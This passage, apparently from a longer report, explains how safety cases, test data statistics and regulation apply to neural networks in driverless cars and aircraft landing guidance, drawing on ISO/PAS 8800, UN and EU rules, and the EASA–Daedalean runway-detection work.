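ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It gives detail that ISO 21448 lacks on how developers should specify, collect and check training and test data, and how they should argue that a network's remaining errors are acceptable. Data need this attention because, as Abrecht and colleagues explain, standard training gives every example equal weight, even though missing a pedestrian can do far more harm than missing a parked car. Developers can correct for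 this by giving dangerous errors more weight or by including more examples of situations where they could occur.

### How sure is the argument?

A safety case can contain good test results and still be wrong, because the tests may not represent the road. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, a talk based on an article written with Herd, explains where such errors enter. Ideally, a developer would prove that a network gives a safe output for every possible input. Since no network is perfect, the developer sets a target for how often it must succeed:

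P(safe output for an input from the ODD) ≥ 1 − *ε*,

where *ε* is the tolerable failure rate, such as 1 in 2,000. This probability is not directly measurable either, so engineers measure the network's detection rate on a limited set of images. The argument depends on whether those images represent the ODD and whether a good detection rate means that the car will be safe.

Burton recommends marking each place where a safety case depends on such a judgement and adding a separate argument for it. These places, called assurance claim points, concern the case's assumptions, reasoning and evidence. For a pedestrian detector, one assumption is that everyone agrees what a pedestrian is and where one might appear. The reasoning could fail if the engineers have overlooked a cause of missed detections, and the evidence could fail if their test images differ from real road scenes.

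An invented example shows why this separation is useful. If the test images are representative, engineers are 99 per cent sure that their detector meets its target. But they are only 80 per cent sure that the images are representative. Their confidence in the claim is then guaranteed to be only

0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 0.79, or 79 per cent.

Running more of the same tests might raise the 99 per cent to 99.9, but the total would rise only to about 80 per cent. Comparing the test images with recordings from the road would be more useful.

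The numbers are hard to justify, and Burton rates the severity of some doubts in words instead. The most severe level is ignorance, where engineers do not know which features of pedestrians or streets they have missed. Because more calculation does not help there, Burton suggests changing the task to depend less on the missing knowledge, for example by requiring the car to detect all obstacles, human or not, or by restricting the ODD.

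### What regulators require before deployment

The main regulatory systems differ in who has to accept the developer's argument before a car drives without a human.

| Rules | Who decides | What the developer must show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | National approval authorities | Safety management, a safety case, credible tests and monitoring | Not yet in force |
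| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | National approval authorities | A safety concept, safety management, scenario tests and monitoring | In force, with limits on numbers |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The Transport Secretary, after technical approval | That the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Full authorisation system not yet in place |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer | Compliance with vehicle standards, none of which tests driving ability | In force |

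The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving in June 2026. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country applies through its own law. Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported instead that the rules would take effect in about a month.

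Both texts require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. This approach suits a system that will meet situations no test covers, but it makes approval depend on how well the authority can judge an argument. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, calls the regulations a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

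The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets detailed rules for driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It lists low sun as a possible cause of a critical scenario and includes missed detections among the hazards that can occur without a fault. The vehicle must recognise when it is leaving its ODD, and the listed conditions include rain, fog and light intensity but not smoke or dust, so a developer would have to think of those.

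A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a suggested acceptance criterion. Showing by driving that a system meets it would take about 30 million hours without a death. EU rules have limited most driverless models to 1,500 registrations a year, and 1,500 vehicles each driving 12 hours a day would need more than four and a half years to reach that total. An authority cannot wait for that evidence before approving the first vehicle, so it also audits the company, examines the safety concept, runs scenario tests and checks whether the company's simulations are credible.

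The regulation also bars a vehicle from resuming normal operation after a crash until self-checks or a human operator have confirmed that it is in a safe state. Self-checks alone might not have stopped the Cruise robotaxi, whose software had no record of the woman underneath it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires a vehicle to pass a "self-driving test", meaning that it can drive itself safely and legally. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, UK ministers proposed judging this against the standard of a careful and competent driver, including how well the vehicle anticipates hazards and adapts to road conditions. They consider this a higher standard than that of the average driver. The consultation closed on 9 September, and details of the authorisation process were still to come. The government had earlier planned to have the necessary secondary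 legislation by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. An examiner can pass a person after a short drive because people who handle ordinary traffic well usually also know not to keep driving with someone under the car. When a machine does well on the same drive, that is weaker evidence of how it will handle situations the drive did not include.

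Britain has also had a separate permit route for driverless passenger services since May 2026. In September, Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that nobody had used it. Wayve's cars on Uber operate under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards without prior approval from NHTSA. These standards cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights, but include no test of whether an automated driving system can recognise a pedestrian. States can add their own conditions, as California does with its permits.

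NHTSA's 2026 examination of Tesla's Cybercab concerns the car's certification under these standards. Complying with all of them would not show how well the Cybercab's cameras work in glare. NHTSA can still seek a recall, but only once the cars are on the road.

The agency is considering a broader approach. In October 2026, it submitted a paper to the UN group working on automated driving, with potential chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Cruise's and Waymo's cars have failed in some of these areas, but the list does not bind any company.

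### A complete argument with a missing hazard

The main criticism of safety cases is that the developer writes them. The developer chooses the assumptions, lists the hazards and often runs the tests, so the argument can address every listed hazard and still omit one that kills someone. An outside assessor who checks only whether each claim has evidence will not notice the omission.

The EU's new rules for automated parking show how this could happen. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards unlimited sales of cars that park themselves. In the tests, such a car must stop for the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The manufacturer specifies the size of this object. If the manufacturer chooses a standing toddler, a test with a dummy of that height will not show whether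 the car stops for a toddler lying on the ground. The approval authority can demand extra test conditions, but these will include a toddler lying down only if someone there thinks of it.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that no other method lists situations nobody has imagined either, and that a written argument lets other people see its assumptions. This would probably have helped at Uber, where operators routinely met jaywalkers but the software did not include jaywalking among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. If a safety case had claimed that the car could predict the path of anyone on the road, a reviewer would have had an obvious reason to ask those operators whether that was true.

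The reply is weaker for the Cruise crash, because a reviewer would have needed to imagine another vehicle throwing a person under the car. But developers can adopt rules that work without a complete list of causes. Koopman's rule that a car must stay still after a collision until it has accounted for everyone nearby would cover that crash and many others. Burton's suggestion to detect every obstacle, whatever its type, also works without such a list.

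Even with such rules, some hazards will be found only by driving. Burton therefore recommends introducing vehicles in stages and watching for early signs of trouble. Suppose an unknown failure occurs on average once per million hours of driving, each car drives 12 hours a day, and engineers need 60 days to fix the failure after it first appears. With 3,000 cars, the first failure would occur after about 28 days on average, and about two more would follow before the fix. With 100 cars, the first would take more than two years on average, but the chance of another before the fix would be only about 7 per cent.

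## Approving a neural network that finds the runway: aviation's method

A developer of driverless cars can start with a small fleet and correct failures as they appear, but aviation authorities approve aircraft software before it enters service. Their rules assume that engineers can explain what each part of the software is for, which nobody can do for a trained neural network.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autopilot software, proposed another way to approve a neural network in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). Their example was a camera system that finds a runway and guides an aircraft towards it. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), an updated edition of the 2021 sequel, applies the method to a system that detects other aircraft. Daedalean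 also tried the method on a prototype of the landing system with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and the test flights.

The prototype's camera takes six pictures a second. One network finds the runway, and another estimates six numbers that describe its outline, including the point where its sides would meet if extended to the horizon. Ordinary software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position. It needs the runway's width from a database, because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one farther away.

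### Why engineers cannot trace a network to its requirements

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. If the software must sound a warning when the wheels are up below 500 feet, a reviewer can find the lines that do this. Tracing code back to requirements also exposes code that matches none, which might do something nobody intended. For critical software, engineers must also show that their tests run all of the code.

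The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and would be much the same for a network with a different task. The network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, called weights, and no particular weight implements the requirement not to mistake a road for a runway. Processing a single picture can run nearly every line of the code, so a test that runs every line shows very little. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the American and European standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on a planned standard, cites the missing link between learned design and requirements as a reason for new rules. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, who studied a network that reads runway signs, also found several aspects of machine learning incompatible with existing standards.

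EASA and Daedalean keep the traditional requirements and system tests but add steps for data and training between them. Engineers specify the data, train the network and test it. Then they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its outputs. They have to show that the network's error rate stays below a stated limit in the conditions where it will operate, instead of showing that every line of code meets a requirement.

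### Defining the conditions and covering them with data

Daedalean's prototype is designed for daylight, with visibility above 4 km and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. It gives guidance from 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) to 0.3 nautical miles (0.6 km) before the runway, on approaches at angles between 2.5 and 8 degrees. The runway must have a hard surface and visible markings.

Balduzzi and colleagues checked whether their pictures covered these conditions by dividing the range of each of three position measurements into ten intervals. About 700 of the 1,000 resulting combinations contained at least one picture. Most of the empty ones were positions that are dangerous to fly in. The data also lacked desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres, and included too little bad weather. The researchers acknowledge that the data were not complete enough.

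The 70 per cent figure depends on how finely engineers divide the conditions. With one interval per measurement, coverage would be 100 per cent. If they also divided three angles of the aircraft's orientation into ten intervals each, there would be a million combinations, and most would probably contain no pictures. A single picture in a combination doesn't show that the network works in those conditions. Engineers can fill gaps with computer-generated pictures, but must then show that the network responds to them as it does to real ones.

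The list of conditions may be incomplete. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue that experts can often state the range of each condition but not how complex conditions, such as weather, affect one another. Their software works out the operating conditions from recorded data and counts a new situation as covered if it is close enough to recorded ones. This avoids claiming to cover combinations that nobody has flown, but it can't show that something nobody measured, such as smoke, matters.

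### How many pictures a guarantee takes

A network's error rate on test pictures will differ from its true error rate because of chance. Suppose engineers test it on *n* independent pictures and count each answer as right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two rates differ by *ε* or more:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nε*²).

To be 99.9 per cent sure that the measured rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the true one, engineers set both the right-hand side and *ε* to 0.001. The number of pictures is then

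*n* = ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 3.8 million.

If the network gets 0.3 per cent of these pictures wrong, the engineers can be 99.9 per cent confident that its true error rate is between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent.

| Confidence | Margin in percentage points | Independent pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 38,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 3.8 million |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 380 million |
| 99.9999% | 0.1 | 7.3 million |

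A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many pictures, but making the guarantee a thousand times less likely to fail requires less than twice as many.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so it requires more pictures than necessary when errors are rare. If the network made no errors, the zero-failure method used for mileage would need only about 6,900 pictures to show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the true error rate is below 0.1 per cent.

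The calculation is valid only if engineers choose the network before they see the test results. If they test 100 finished networks and keep the best, it may have scored highest by luck. To guarantee the 0.1-point margin for all 100 at once, they need 6.1 million pictures. Developers following the EASA and Daedalean process therefore have no access to the test pictures while they train the network, and ideally a different team collects them.

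Engineers can't use the training pictures in place of the separate test, because training selects one network from an enormous number of possible ones. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible versions. With a million training pictures, a bound that holds for every version has a margin of about 235 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Tighter bounds exist, but they are still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed only about 5 per cent accuracy for a network that got 65 per cent of its validation pictures right.

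In their example, they used a formula that assumes errors follow a bell curve. They imagined a test set of a million pictures and assumed its errors would match those measured on their validation pictures. They also left out one runway where the network consistently erred in one direction, probably because of too little training data. The example explains the method but is not good evidence that the system is accurate, since the system has to work on runways it was not trained on.

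### Why video frames count for less

The camera would collect a million pictures in 46 hours of approaches, and Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that 20 people could label them in about six weeks. At that rate, collecting 3.8 million pictures would take only 176 hours of flying. But errors in successive frames, like the false alarms of a car's monitor, are not independent, because the frames show nearly the same scene.

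Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames. This means that 18 successive frames provide roughly as much information about the average error as one independent picture. Matching 3.8 million independent pictures would therefore take 68 million frames, or about 3,200 hours of approaches. A million frames would count as about 56,000 independent pictures, so the margin at 99.9 per cent confidence would be 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.2.

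Even this estimate is probably too optimistic, because the researchers measured how errors varied around each approach's average. If the network places a runway slightly too far left throughout an approach, the calculation misses that constant error. To find errors that depend on the runway, engineers need pictures of many different runways, and the world has far fewer than 3.8 million runways.

The bound also says nothing about conditions missing from the test. Suppose a network is wrong on 0.1 per cent of pictures in ordinary surroundings and 20 per cent in deserts, but the test set contains no deserts. If 5 per cent of the pictures it meets in service show deserts, its true error rate is

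0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20 ≈ 1.1 per cent.

This is 11 times the measured rate. Testing on more pictures without deserts would reduce the stated margin but not reveal the problem.

### Monitoring the pictures in flight

Because the guarantee covers only familiar conditions, EASA and Daedalean's method includes a monitor that rejects unfamiliar pictures during flight. In tests, Daedalean's monitor accepted 96.4 per cent of the runway pictures, and 98.6 per cent of the pictures it accepted showed a runway. The runways it wrongly rejected were hard to see, very far away or very close. The test pictures without runways were false detections from earlier flights, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would handle a new kind of mistake.

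The monitor was not ready for the test flights in Florida in March 2021. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. The system mostly performed well over 18 approaches, including some to runways that were not in its training data. On two approaches with parallel runways, it failed to lock on to the correct one, but its estimated uncertainty was very high and it gave no guidance. In low light outside its operating limits, it failed to detect a runway that the FAA's pilots could see. Even 18 perfect approaches would not have ruled out a failure rate of 15 per cent.

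### Combining the network with the rest of the aircraft

An error in a single frame need not affect the guidance, because ordinary software combines the results from many frames. Daedalean's tracker drops a runway only after the network has missed it several times in a row. If the network misses the runway in 10 per cent of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of losing the runway during five minutes is 1.6 per cent with a limit of five misses and about 1 in 6 million with a limit of ten.

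These figures also assume that the network's misses are independent from frame to frame. If it still misses 10 per cent of frames but each miss has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the tracker would lose the runway about seven times in five minutes, even with the limit of ten. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that a complete assessment would have to include such correlations.

A Kalman filter then predicts the aircraft's movement and combines the prediction with each new position estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The filter smooths out errors that vary from frame to frame, but not an error that stays the same, such as the one on a test approach where the database had the runway's width slightly wrong. If a runway is 32 metres wide and the database gives 30, the system calculates a distance of 2.8 km when the aircraft is 3 km away. The calculated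 height is wrong by the same proportion, so the approach angle is still right.

How serious a failure is depends on who is flying and whether anyone notices. The table gives some of Balduzzi and colleagues' ratings.

| Failure | System advises a pilot | System lands the aircraft itself |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance stops without an alert | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong, with an alert | Minor | Minor |
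| Guidance is wrong, without an alert | Major | Catastrophic |

In aviation, a system's worst possible failure determines how strictly engineers must develop it. The levels run from A, for catastrophic failures, to E, for failures with no effect on safety. The landing guidance needs level C when it advises a pilot and level A when it lands the aircraft itself.

### Rules and standards by December 2026

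EASA called the 2020 study "a first major step" but noted that it relied on assumptions and a single example. In 2021, the agency published guidance for machine learning that assists people, with Daedalean's landing system as one example. A later EASA concept paper added guidance for systems that work in a team with people. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA states what developers must achieve but has no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

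In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed rules on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU's AI Act, and opened a three-month consultation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). It planned a second proposal for 2026 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). In September 2026, it was still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). EASA appears not to have issued final rules by early December.

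The planned standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324, was due in June 2026, but there is no public sign that it appeared. A first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The first edition would cover only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. It could therefore apply to Daedalean's system as an aid to a pilot, but not as an automatic landing system. The EUROCAE working group's web page, *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for supporting information.

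The FAA does not appear to have adopted binding rules specifically for neural networks. It treated landing guidance for small private aircraft as a low-risk first use and wanted the Daedalean project to inform its policy, but the resulting study states that it is not FAA policy. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA said their leaders would regularly review work on certification and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Neither agency is publicly known to have approved Daedalean's landing system or any other neural network that guides a landing.

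### What test data cannot prove

Regulators generally require catastrophic failures on airliners to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, showing this through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Testing on pictures also falls far short of this standard. Even if a landing depended on a single picture, 3.8 million pictures without an error would show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 2 in a million. The limits for small private aircraft are less strict, but it would still be hard to show with data alone that an automatic landing system meets them.

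Ordinary software doesn't have to meet such a statistical test. Regulators accept it, even at level A, based on requirements, reviews and tests, without a measured failure rate. Supporters of neural networks could object to this difference, but reviewers can read ordinary code and check it against the requirements, which they can't do with a network's weights.

An aircraft can be designed so that a neural network's unexpected errors don't cause harm. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends monitors that detect unsafe behaviour and switch to a safe alternative. During a landing, ordinary software could compare the camera's position estimate with GPS and make the aircraft climb away if they differ too much. Existing rules already cover this kind of software. An aircraft can usually abandon a landing safely, whereas a car on a fast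 road may have no equally safe option.

As with Mobileye's two perception channels, engineers would still have to show that the network and its monitor rarely fail together. The FAA and Daedalean also wanted to find out whether the camera system could serve as a backup when GPS fails or someone jams it, but the monitor would then have nothing to compare the camera with. A pilot can still look out of the window, and Balduzzi and colleagues rate wrong guidance that the system doesn't detect as only "major" because they expect the pilot to see and correct it. The Patriot crews and the Uber operator show how unreliable such supervision can be. Without a pilot or GPS, the aircraft would need another independent check. A radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, could show that the aircraft was too low, but not that it was about to land on a road.
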